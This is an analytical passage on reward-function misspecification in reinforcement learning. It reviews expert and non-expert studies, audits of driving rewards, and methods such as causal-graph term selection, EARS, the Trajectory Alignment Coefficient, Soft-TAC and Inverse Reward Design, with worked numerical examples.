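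$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{and} \quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

Suppose reward A keeps an agent fed for 60 steps with one algorithm and 10 with another, while reward B keeps it fed for 50 steps with either. A designer who tries only the first algorithm will choose A, though B is better on average.

If reward functions rank differently in different settings, nearly every one is overfitted to something by this definition, so the size of the difference is what matters. The researchers used a simple algorithm called Q-learning to train agents on 5,196 reward functions, ten times each. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agents went without hunger over all of training, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

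| Setting changed | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 0.11 |

The measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.12 means the two rankings agree on which of two rewards is better 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One reward function kept agents fed for about 47 steps per run with a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 6 with 0.99. When the researchers compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts, five of the six correlations lay between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25.

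The discount factor is a doubtful test of overfitting, because changing it can also change which policy is optimal. The learning rate doesn't have this problem, and its correlation is just as low. But some of the disagreement is noise. In the first ten runs, one reward gave a total of 232,055 fed steps with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap shrank by nearly half. Ranking the same rewards twice under identical settings would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

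### What thirty experts wrote

The researchers also asked 30 people with experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty in an hour. Most were PhD students. These experts chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud as they worked. Their reward had to work wherever the food and water were. To check this, the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward in every layout and compared its task score with the score from the simplest correct reward.

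Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53%) failed in at least one layout. Twenty-five worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. On the smaller grid, the walk between food and water takes three steps at best and nine at worst, so the chance of finishing it without becoming thirsty drops from 73% to 39%. Each new agent got a random layout and the experts tried only about four different rewards each, so some experts may never have seen their reward fail.

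The study's other headline figure is that 68% of experts overfitted their reward. That is 15 of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout. This figure is less convincing. A final reward counted as overfitted if one the expert had tried earlier did clearly better with any one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 runs, which is only four more steps per 200-step run. An expert who tried four rewards had nine chances to be counted as overfitting, because each of the three earlier rewards was tested with three algorithms. The measure also ignores the algorithm the expert used, so it doesn't establish that the final reward suited that algorithm better, as the formal definition requires. Some cases were still stark. One expert tried a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for about 28 steps per run,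 then submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2 steps.

Nearly all the experts (97%) used some form of reward shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the simple reward.

### Scoring each step on its own merits

The recordings suggest why so many rewards failed. Most of the experts (83%) judged how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. One reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than of hunger. This expert submitted the following reward:

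| Situation | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

This is a reasonable ranking of the four situations, but the algorithm adds up the points. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a good trip, the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, eats for ten steps, which is the average wait for thirst, and walks back. It earns 9 × 0.3 on the way out, 10 while eating and −9 on the way back, a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking for those 28 steps, it earns up to 28 × 0.3, or 8.4. The optimal policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Under the simplest correct reward, the trip earns ten points and staying at the water earns none.

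Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues conclude that overlooking this was the main cause of the invalid rewards. Their evidence is a qualitative reading of what people said, and scoring situations one at a time didn't always lead to an invalid reward. Twenty-five experts scored them that way but only 16 rewards failed, so at least nine of those experts wrote a valid reward. Recognizing the problem didn't always prevent it. One expert warned that giving points for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, then submitted a reward that gave 0.5 points for that state and failed when the food and water were far apart.

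People without technical training make the same mistake. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without stepping in the garden. They responded to single moves on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). For 36 of the 39, the responses to a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden added up to more than zero, so a dog that maximised its total reward would repeat the loop and never enter the house. When another 37 people trained one dog over several sessions, 24 still rewarded the loop.

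The participants didn't think dogs were too short-sighted to exploit this, since 92% in the first experiment said a dog would accept two scoldings to get four rounds of praise. They seem to have meant each reward as a comment, "that was the right move", rather than as a quantity to add up. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, found a strong bias of this kind across three further sets of experiments. Reacting to a dog's moves is different from writing a rule in advance, but the experts in Hungry Thirsty appear to have treated their four numbers in much the same way.

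### Attempts with other experts and another task

The closest thing to a replication of the expert study uses a different task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the weights of eight reward terms for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should land on a pad. Six used a scoring aid that the study was testing. Of the five who didn't, four chose weights that produced agents that never landed on the pad. The fifth person's agents landed on it 99% of the time.

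Two of the four failed rewards have sign errors. One designer gave 20 points for crashing, and another rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. A third failed reward had the same signs as the successful one on nearly every term but very different proportions. The successful reward weighted progress towards the pad twice as heavily as a safe landing, while the failed one weighted it a tenth as heavily. The study measured what trained agents did, so its results don't show whether a reward had the wrong optimal policy or was too hard to learn from.

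Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) returned to Hungry Thirsty in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions and asked which one better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. Without further help, the practitioners chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. This isn't independent evidence, because Booth and Knox co-wrote the paper, the rewards came from their earlier data, and the researchers deliberately included some that score situations one at a time. The results still suggest that experts have trouble recognising a bad reward as well as avoiding one.

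These samples are too small to give precise failure rates. If these experts were a random sample of all experts, 16 failures out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 70%, and four out of five with 38% to 96%. They were also volunteers working on an unfamiliar task, and in the first study they had only an hour. A professional who spends months on one system has more time to find mistakes. The studies do show that expertise doesn't reliably prevent serious errors, even when the whole reward consists of four numbers.

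### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Researchers who had much more than an hour also published flawed rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), the survey of 19 self-driving papers mentioned earlier, develops eight sanity checks for reward functions and examines ten of the papers closely.

| What to look for | What the survey found |
|---|---|
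| Hints about behaviour, added without a safe method | Hints in most papers, as noted earlier |
| A ranking of runs that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes an agent can learn | None that were catastrophic; one car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing concerns, such as passenger comfort | All 10 rewards lacked at least one |
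| Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count given |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first five checks is faulty, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. For example, tuning by trial and error is reasonable if the designer tunes only a separate set of hints, or learns something new about what the task requires by watching the agent.

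The second and third checks take only simple arithmetic. Suppose a reward gives one point per kilometre and subtracts 25 for a crash. On a ten-kilometre trip, finishing scores 10, staying parked scores 0, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 25 = −20. The order is right, so the reward passes the second check. But two completed trips and one crash halfway add up to 0, the same as staying parked. The car covers 25 kilometres in those three trips, so driving scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 25 kilometres.

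Knox and colleagues compared such figures with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 would be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training.

A researcher might defend a small crash penalty on practical grounds. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty is heavy, it may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. If the penalty stays small, a compromise made for early training remains part of how the objective defines good driving.

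The survey found no catastrophic loopholes, possibly because trial and error had already removed them. Trial and error is useful for this, but it works only for faults the designer can see in the agent's behaviour, and a tolerance for rare crashes is much harder to see there.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other general framework for validating driving rewards, but describes some of these checks as impractical to do by hand. For instance, it is very hard to work out whether a reward encourages any undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. Comparing a crash with a parked car is easier, and would have exposed flaws in seven of the nine rewards.

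### What people without AI training write

Rani and colleagues tested whether non-experts are better at writing goals or reward functions. They recruited 15 people online, ten of whom had never taken an AI course. Each person watched videos of three tasks: the suitcase robot, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that has to deliver a passenger and keep its battery charged. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour shown. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

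| | Goals | Reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with nothing needless | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but overspecified | 6 | 16 |
| Correct but underspecified | 0 | 4 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 24 |
| Total | 45 | 45 |

The researchers expected goals to be easier than reward functions, but participants got 47% of the reward functions right and only 18% of the goals. The experts in Hungry Thirsty also got 47% right, but the match is a coincidence. Their reward functions had to work in every layout of a world with random events, while the ones in this study only had to reproduce the behavior in one video.

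The paper contradicts itself about whether the 37 incorrect goals said too much or too little. Its main table labels them all "incorrect because gave subset", which would mean that people left facts out. The text instead reports that 75% added wrong facts and 0.027% left some out, where 0.027% is probably a typo for 2.7%, or one goal in 37. The text is more believable than the table because, as noted earlier, the most common mistake was to list facts that are true only partway through a run.

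In a follow-up, the researchers changed the videos to highlight when a fact stopped being true, and five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward functions right. This supports the text, because the change should have helped much less if people had been leaving facts out. The result also suggests that the original videos caused much of the trouble, rather than goals as such.

In a second follow-up, 15 people wrote objectives only for the suitcase robot and scored facts without tying them to actions. They got ten goals and ten reward functions right. The success rate for rewards was 67%, compared with 47% in the main study, where the table included actions. The researchers nevertheless conclude that including actions made rewards easier to write in the main study. The difference between the two studies may have more to do with the choice of task.

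People overspecified more often than they underspecified, contrary to another of the researchers' predictions. In the main study, 22 correct objectives were overspecified and four were underspecified. In the follow-ups, every correct objective was overspecified. The paper's definition partly explains this, because it counts any non-zero score beyond the minimum as overspecification, and the table of six or seven facts by four or five actions had at least 24 cells to fill in.

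More importantly, the study gave participants a short list of every relevant fact. When designers leave something out, like the water on the floor, it's usually because they didn't think of it, and participants with such a list could hardly make that mistake. The results are therefore good evidence that people add needless detail, but little evidence of how often they forget something that matters.

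Most participants (87%) found goals easier to specify than reward functions. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the mental demand of writing a goal at 9.4 and of writing a reward function at 12.7, and they took 82 seconds for a goal and 149 for a reward function. They also seem to have felt more successful with goals, rating their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for reward functions, although they got far more of the goals wrong. The significance tests treat the 45 answers as independent, but the answers came from only 15 people, so the differences look more certain than they are.

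The tasks also hid the mistake that the experts made. Nothing in them happened by chance, and the researchers note that the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, so a person could score each step separately without the agent collecting points forever. If the tasks had allowed loops, the non-experts would probably have written fewer correct reward functions, but their goals would have been unaffected because the shortest plan never goes in circles.

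Reading an objective was much easier than writing one. When a separate group of 15 people saw a correct objective and chose which of three videos matched it, they were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions, compared with 33% for guessing. But every objective in that test was correct, so it didn't measure whether people would notice that a flawed reward would produce unexpected behavior.

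## Choosing reward terms and weights, and checking them before training

Most reward functions are weighted sums, so the designer has to decide which terms to include and how much weight to give each. Designers who work by trial and error discover a faulty reward only after training an agent on it. Several methods can help them make these choices or check the resulting reward before training.

### From objectives to measurable outcomes

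Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe a procedure meant for people with no background in reinforcement learning. The designer lists everything they want from the task, then asks why each item matters and replaces it with the answer. They repeat this until the answers are things they want for their own sake, and then find something to measure for each. The paper's driving example works out like this:

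| First list | After asking why | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Less cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Less discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

(Jerk is how abruptly the acceleration changes.)

Asking why someone wants a reward term protects against overspecification. If they want to avoid tolls only to save money, rewarding lower total cost instead lets the car take a toll road that saves more in fuel than it charges.

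Making a full list protects against underspecification. This protection is weaker than asking why each term is there, because a designer can't question a term they never wrote down. Starting from a ready-made list helps. For driving, Knox and colleagues also mention obeying the law, wear on the vehicle, pollution, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents. They add that the right balance between these interests may differ by region or manufacturer.

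A poor choice of measures can misspecify an objective. In the example, peak acceleration is a poor stand-in for collisions because an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian raises it, while knocking over a cyclist at walking pace might hardly affect it. For measures that an agent could game, Shi and Knox advise using several at once, so that the agent can satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the designer wants. If an objective has no measure, they suggest splitting it into smaller objectives.

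### Dropping terms that others already cover

Some measurements are expensive, and some are redundant because one outcome largely determines another. Shi and Knox therefore ask the designer to draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has direct causes in the graph and all of them are covered.

Suppose only trip duration and jerk affect passenger satisfaction. Surveying passengers costs 10 units, and measuring duration, trip cost or jerk costs 1 unit each. Selecting duration, trip cost and jerk covers all four outcomes, including satisfaction, for 3 units instead of 13.

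For larger graphs, the paper proves that a selection works exactly when it includes at least one variable on every path from a root cause to a required outcome. If a path had none, its root would be uncovered because it has no causes to stand in for it, and every later variable on the path would be uncovered too. Finding the cheapest selection is the same problem as finding the cheapest way to cut a network of pipes, which computers solve quickly.

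This step can undo the previous one because it lets a cause replace the outcome the designer cares about. Suppose the graph shows speed as the only cause of both journey time and collisions. Speed then covers both, and the algorithm will select it alone if it is easy to measure. But a reward proportional to speed is highest either at full speed or at a standstill, depending on the sign of the weight, and the designer wants something in between. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, rewarding speed instead of journey time also led the agents to leave cars parked on the ramp.

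Leaving an arrow out of the diagram causes a similar problem. If passengers also care about the temperature in the car, duration and jerk don't fully capture their satisfaction, and the reward gives the car no incentive to keep them warm. It is safer to keep the outcome itself, in this case passenger satisfaction, in the reward whenever measuring it is practical.

Shi and Knox also give a looser version for designers who don't know all the costs or causes. This version lets them add shaping terms if the agent would otherwise have too little to learn from. Potential-based terms would be the safe choice.

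### Finding the weights by asking questions

Wrong weights are a common source of misspecification, and the last step of the procedure addresses them. In the earlier driving example, the penalty for a hard acceleration should have been 1 point, the same as for an extra minute. Setting that weight to 0.8 made a skilled agent drive aggressively, because calm driving scores best only if the weight is above about 0.83.

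Instead of guessing a number, the designer can answer questions about hypothetical trips. If the weight could be anything from 0 to 3, each question can cut the remaining range in half:

| Would you accept ... | Answer | The weight is between |
|---|---|---|
| 3 more minutes to avoid 2 hard accelerations? | No | 0 and 1.5 |
| 3 more minutes to avoid 4? | Yes | 0.75 and 1.5 |
| 9 more minutes to avoid 8? | No | 0.75 and 1.125 |
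| 15 more minutes to avoid 16? | Yes | 0.94 and 1.125 |

After four answers, every weight still in the range makes calm driving the best choice.

With more terms, the possible weights form a region in several dimensions, and each answer slices part of it away. Shi and Knox use an established optimisation method that picks each question so that the cut passes near the centre of what is left. For n terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to

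$$n \log \frac{nR}{\varepsilon}$$

where R is the size of the initial region and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. Because of the logarithm, precision is cheap. Making the weights ten times as precise adds a fixed number of questions, however precise they already are.

The method asks only questions that earlier answers leave open, so the answers can never contradict each other. The paper counts this as an advantage, but contradictions are useful for finding mistakes. If the designer answers the second question wrongly, the range becomes 0 to 0.75, and correct answers to later questions can only push the estimate up towards 0.75, which again makes a skilled agent drive aggressively. Nothing in the procedure reveals the error. Mistakes also become more likely as the range narrows, because the two options become almost equally good. Repeating a few early questions would be a sensible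 precaution.

Shi and Knox prove that their selection algorithm finds the minimum-cost cover. They take the bound on the number of questions from earlier work in optimisation. They report no experiments or user study. It is not yet clear whether non-experts can draw a usable causal graph or reliably answer questions like the fourth one.

### Letting language models propose the terms

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) automate a similar process and test it on simulated tasks. Their method, EARS, is for cases where running an agent is slow or dangerous, so it never samples from the environment.

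In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They follow a fixed series of prompts to list what people might want, drop whatever they can't measure from the agent's observations, and write each remaining objective as a short Python function. For a pandemic, the terms might be the share of people who are critically ill, the strictness of the current restrictions, and hospital capacity. The stakeholder model also guesses the lowest and highest total each term could reach over a run.

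The second stage sets the weights. EARS makes up imaginary runs by picking a random total for each term within its guessed range. Each run is therefore just a short list of numbers, and it may describe something that could never happen. A person or a language model picks the better of two runs, which differ in at most two terms. This limit should make them easier to compare. For the next pair, EARS chooses the two runs whose ranking varies most across the sets of weights that still fit the earlier answers.

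The researchers used the COVID, diabetes and highway simulations from Pan and colleagues' study, each with two different "true" rewards to recover. To judge a reward, they used it to rank 500 real runs and compared that ranking with the true reward's. A score of 1 means the rankings match, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The main baseline was to ask a language model to write the reward function directly. It received either no description of the objective, a realistic one such as a careful person might write, or a very detailed one produced by a model that had seen the true reward's code. EARS could use the same descriptions, with a language model reading them and judging the imaginary runs. With the detailed description, the scores included these:

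| True reward | Direct prompt | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: illness, restrictions, stable policy | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes: health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Diabetes: cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps, comfort | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The sixth reward added a political penalty to the pandemic task. EARS scored only 0.32 on it, and the direct prompt did worse.

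A detailed description in the prompt often produced no better reward than no description. For the patient's health risk, the direct prompt scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. Each score is an average of three attempts with a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the three are indistinguishable. Detail did help with simple objectives such as average speed, where it raised the score from 0.67 to 1.00.

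One possible explanation is that even the detailed text was incomplete. For health risk, it mentioned "a non-linear transformation" of blood sugar without giving the formula. But EARS scored 0.84 from the same text, so the direct prompt was also a poor way to use the information available. Judging many specific trade-offs seems to be easier for a language model than writing a balanced formula in one go. It also takes more computation, because each judgment is a majority vote of three answers. With the realistic description of the three-part traffic reward, however, EARS did worse than the direct prompt, which scored only 0.27.

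EARS also did well when the judgments came from the true reward instead of a language model. With 2,000 noisy judgments, it scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and diabetes tasks. These figures are probably too favourable. The true reward can score only real runs, so the researchers fitted a substitute judge for the imaginary ones, using the same 500 real runs they used for the final test.

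In the same set-up, skipping the first stage and using the raw observations as terms lowered the two diabetes scores from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. This suggests that well-chosen terms matter a lot even with plenty of judgments for setting the weights. EARS needed no more judgments than two methods that learned from real runs, but those methods trained neural networks on raw observations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using imaginary runs.

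Nobody trained an agent on the rewards that EARS produced, and no human judged any of the pairs. The scores measure only how faithfully EARS copies an objective. EARS scored 0.97 on average speed, the reward that led to cars being parked on the ramp. According to the realistic description of that reward, a car may even wait on the ramp if this prevents a traffic jam.

### Scoring a draft against a person's rankings

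The score that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025. In practice there is no true reward to compare with, so a person ranks some runs, the draft reward ranks the same runs by their total reward, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

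P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only by the person. Five runs make ten pairs. If the reward ranks seven pairs in the same order as the person, ranks two in the opposite order, and ties one that the person does not, the score is 5/√(10 × 9), or about 0.53.

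This measure scores how closely a reward's ranking of runs matches people's, which is one of Knox and colleagues' sanity checks. Adding potential-based hints doesn't change the score if the runs being compared start from the same state. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change it either.

The score can also cover gambles. Suppose a safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. Driving with a 10% chance of a crash then earns 4 points on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The rankings differ on one of the six pairs these four options form, which gives a score of 0.67.

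Ties lower the score surprisingly little. A reward that gets half the pairs right and ties the rest scores 0.71, even if the person had a clear preference every time. Without ties, a reward would have to get about 85% of the pairs right to score as well. An underspecified reward ties good and bad behaviour, so a designer should check the number of ties as well as the score.

### Whether the score helps designers

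In the 2025 study, practitioners choosing between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty picked the better one 65% of the time without help, 93% with the score, and 95% with the score and a chart comparing the rankings. Their ratings of mental workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale.

The test was easier than real design work, and partly circular. The "expert" ranking behind the score came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. Participants could therefore do well just by picking the higher score. A real expert's ranking would take time to produce and would be less closely tied to the right answer.

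The Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues (2026) is closer to practice. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better landing attempt in each. The 11 practitioners then each tuned eight weights to match these choices. All of them could see 15 of the pairs and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the score, updated after every change.

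Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Participants with the score also reported about 30% less workload, though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

The results for individual rewards, with both groups combined, show how far to trust the number:

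| Score of the final reward | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.42 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.61 to 0.73 | 0%, 100%, 99%, 0%, 17% |
| 0.75 to 0.81 | 60%, 100%, 99% |

Low scores went with failure and the highest scores mostly with success, but scores in the middle were a poor guide to the outcome. The reward with a 17% success rate gave 1,000 points for a safe landing, wherever the lander came down, and nothing for anything else. It scored 0.73, higher than two rewards whose agents nearly always hit the pad. A reward like this ties many failed runs, and the formula treats ties leniently, which may have raised the score.

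The researchers assumed that the eight terms were sufficient. This was reasonable because the simulator's default reward uses the same terms, and agents trained with it landed on the pad every time. The study shows that the score can help people set weights, but it doesn't test whether the score helps them choose terms.

### How many rankings the score needs

More comparisons make the score more reliable but take more of the expert's time. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 runs had a correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and 25 runs raised this to 0.93. A small sample can therefore predict the score on a large one, but these correlations don't measure how well the score predicts the trained agent's performance.

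Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested this in a realistic racing game. Their system drafted ten reward functions per round and used the coefficient to choose five to train. An AI model supplied their comparisons, and they later checked how well the coefficient predicted which of two trained agents that model would prefer. It did comfortably better than chance only with about 100 comparisons. Their system had collected at most 40, ten in each of up to four rounds, so they concluded that filtering by the coefficient had probably not helped much.

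Designers also need a source of runs. The researchers took theirs from partly trained agents for Hungry Thirsty, and from agents trained on various rewards for Lunar Lander. A designer starting a new task has no such agents, but could use human demonstrations or write out some runs by hand.

### Learning the weights from the score

Since the practitioners needed dozens of adjustments even with the score, the 2026 paper also lets a computer do the adjusting. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this because it changes in jumps, when a pair switches from disagreement to agreement. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve:

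$$\tilde{\sigma} = \text{average of } \; y \tanh\big(\alpha (G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two runs in a pair, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second, and α controls how steep the curve is. Training adjusts the reward to maximize the average.

Soft-TAC differs from the usual Bradley–Terry training mainly in how it treats answers that strongly contradict the model. Suppose the model scores one run 3 and the other 1, and the person prefers the second. Bradley–Terry training corrects the difference with a strength of 0.88. Soft-TAC with α = 1 corrects it with a strength of only 0.07, because its curve is nearly flat there. It in effect ignores such answers, which is useful if the answer was a slip but harmful if it was the one comparison that exposed a fault.

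Muslimani and colleagues prove that Soft-TAC has the same best solution with or without wrong answers, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes that some available reward fits all the correct answers, and it holds only in the limit as α approaches infinity. In that limit, the curve becomes a step with no slope to learn from. The experiments instead used α = 1.

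In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method, but the difference was not significant. On two simulated robots, Soft-TAC matched or slightly outperformed the usual method, and both fell far short of the true reward. Its clearest advantage was in Gran Turismo, where the researchers used comparisons of lap times to learn a single weight, for progress along the track. The usual method produced a weight of 0.5 and Soft-TAC produced 7.0. Agents trained with the Soft-TAC weight were about seven seconds a lap faster.

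### What agreement on sampled runs can't reveal

A perfect score means only that the reward agrees with the person on the runs they compared. Training then optimizes for the highest reward, which may produce behavior unlike any of those runs.

The suitcase robot with the ten-point bonus for each pick-up is an example. Suppose the designer ranks three runs: prompt delivery first, then slow delivery, then leaving at once. These runs earn 46.5, 37.6 and 0 points, so the two rankings match on every pair and the score is 1. The designer then adds a fourth run, in which the robot repeatedly picks up the suitcase and puts it down for 100 steps, and ranks it last. This run earns 52.6 points, the most of the four, so the score drops to 0. The designer has found the fault without training anything, but only because they thought of the fourth run.

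Having many comparisons doesn't solve this problem if they are all of the same kind. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on more than 52,000 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target. The learned reward agreed with 96.6% of new comparisons, equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.93 if there were no ties. Agents trained on it folded the arm and spun it, and succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave this folding and spinning 45 points on average, and the successful agents 3.4.

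Another robot had to feed a person with a spoon. In nearly all the sampled runs, the spoon approached from the front, so "how far the spoon is in front of the mouth" ranked the runs almost as well as "how far the spoon is from the mouth". The learned reward relied on the first measure, which keeps improving as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head.

Removing irrelevant information from the reward model's input greatly improved the arm's performance. That is a good reason to choose a few relevant terms before fitting weights, as Shi and Knox's procedure and EARS both do. For the same reason, a short handwritten reward is probably less prone to this kind of error than the neural networks Tien and colleagues trained.

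The score also doesn't measure how much risk a reward allows beyond the gambles in the sample. If the designer of the driving reward raises the crash penalty from 50 to 100 points, a 10% chance of crashing is worth −1 on average, which is worse than staying parked. All six pairs now agree and the score is 1. But a 9% chance of crashing is still worth 0.1 points, so the reward ranks crashing on about one trip in eleven above staying parked. Knox and colleagues recommend calculating the break-even crash rate, which shows this problem immediately.

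The comparisons reveal a missing term only if what it would measure affects how the designer ranks the runs. Suppose the robot's reward has no term for water, and the designer compares a run through the wet corridor with an equally long run through the dry one. The designer prefers the dry run but the reward rates them equally, so the score falls below 1, and no change to the existing weights will fix it. A score that stays low whatever the weights are may therefore mean that a term is missing, although inconsistent rankings could also cause it. If every run in the sample stays dry, or the designer ranks the runs from a log that doesn't record water, the score can be perfect even though the robot may still drive through water.

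## Inferring what the designer meant and asking about the rest

Checking a reward before training can still miss faults. Another approach is for the robot to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot can then work out what the reward leaves unclear, and either act cautiously or ask about it.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually have some training environment in mind and pick a reward function that makes the robot behave well there. Their choice is good evidence about what they want in that environment but poor evidence about anything that doesn't occur in it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this observation into a method that calculates how probable each possible true reward is, given the written reward and the training environment. The paper compares this to how people understand speech. "Some of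 the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of measured quantities. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the written ones. Let φ̃ be the total of each quantity when the robot follows w̃ in the training environment, such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses. Then w·φ̃ is what that behaviour is really worth to the designer. The method assumes that a designer with true weights w writes w̃ with probability

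$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{v} e^{\beta\, w \cdot \phi_v}$$

The sum covers every reward v that the designer could have written, and φ_v holds the totals that v would produce. β describes the designer's skill. If β is zero, the designer writes rewards at random, and if it is large, they nearly always write one that produces the best available behaviour in training.

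Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each possible true reward once the robot has seen the written one:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\, P(w)$$

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave w beforehand. Dividing by Z(w) cancels any points that a candidate adds equally to every run. Without this step, a candidate that adds 100 points to every run would look far more probable than the rest, although those points give the designer no reason to write one reward rather than another.

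### The lava example in numbers

In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target while keeping to dirt paths where it can, and never considers that it might meet lava. In a small version of this example, the robot can cross six cells of dirt or take a shortcut over three cells of grass during training. The designer's reward subtracts 3 points for a grass cell and 1 point for any other cell, so lava would get the same penalty as dirt.

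Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to four possible true rewards and assumes that the designer could have written any of them. All four subtract 1 point for dirt, β is 1, and the robot always takes the best route under the written reward.

| Possible true reward | Grass cell | Lava cell | Dirt route | Grass route | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: as written | −3 | −1 | −6 | −9 | 32% |
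| B: lava is terrible | −3 | −10 | −6 | −9 | 32% |
| C: lava is wonderful | −3 | +8 | −6 | −9 | 32% |
| D: grass is fine | −1 | −1 | −6 | −3 | 4% |

If A is the true reward, then writing A, B or C sends the robot along the dirt, which is worth −6, and writing D sends it over the grass, which is worth −9. The designer therefore writes A with probability e⁻⁶/(3e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹), or 0.33. The probability is the same if B or C is the true reward. If D is, the probability is e⁻⁶/(3e⁻⁶ + e⁻³), or 0.04. Rescaling these four numbers to add up to 1 gives the last column. The robot has learned that the designer dislikes grass, but it has learned nothing about lava, even though the written reward assigns lava a value.

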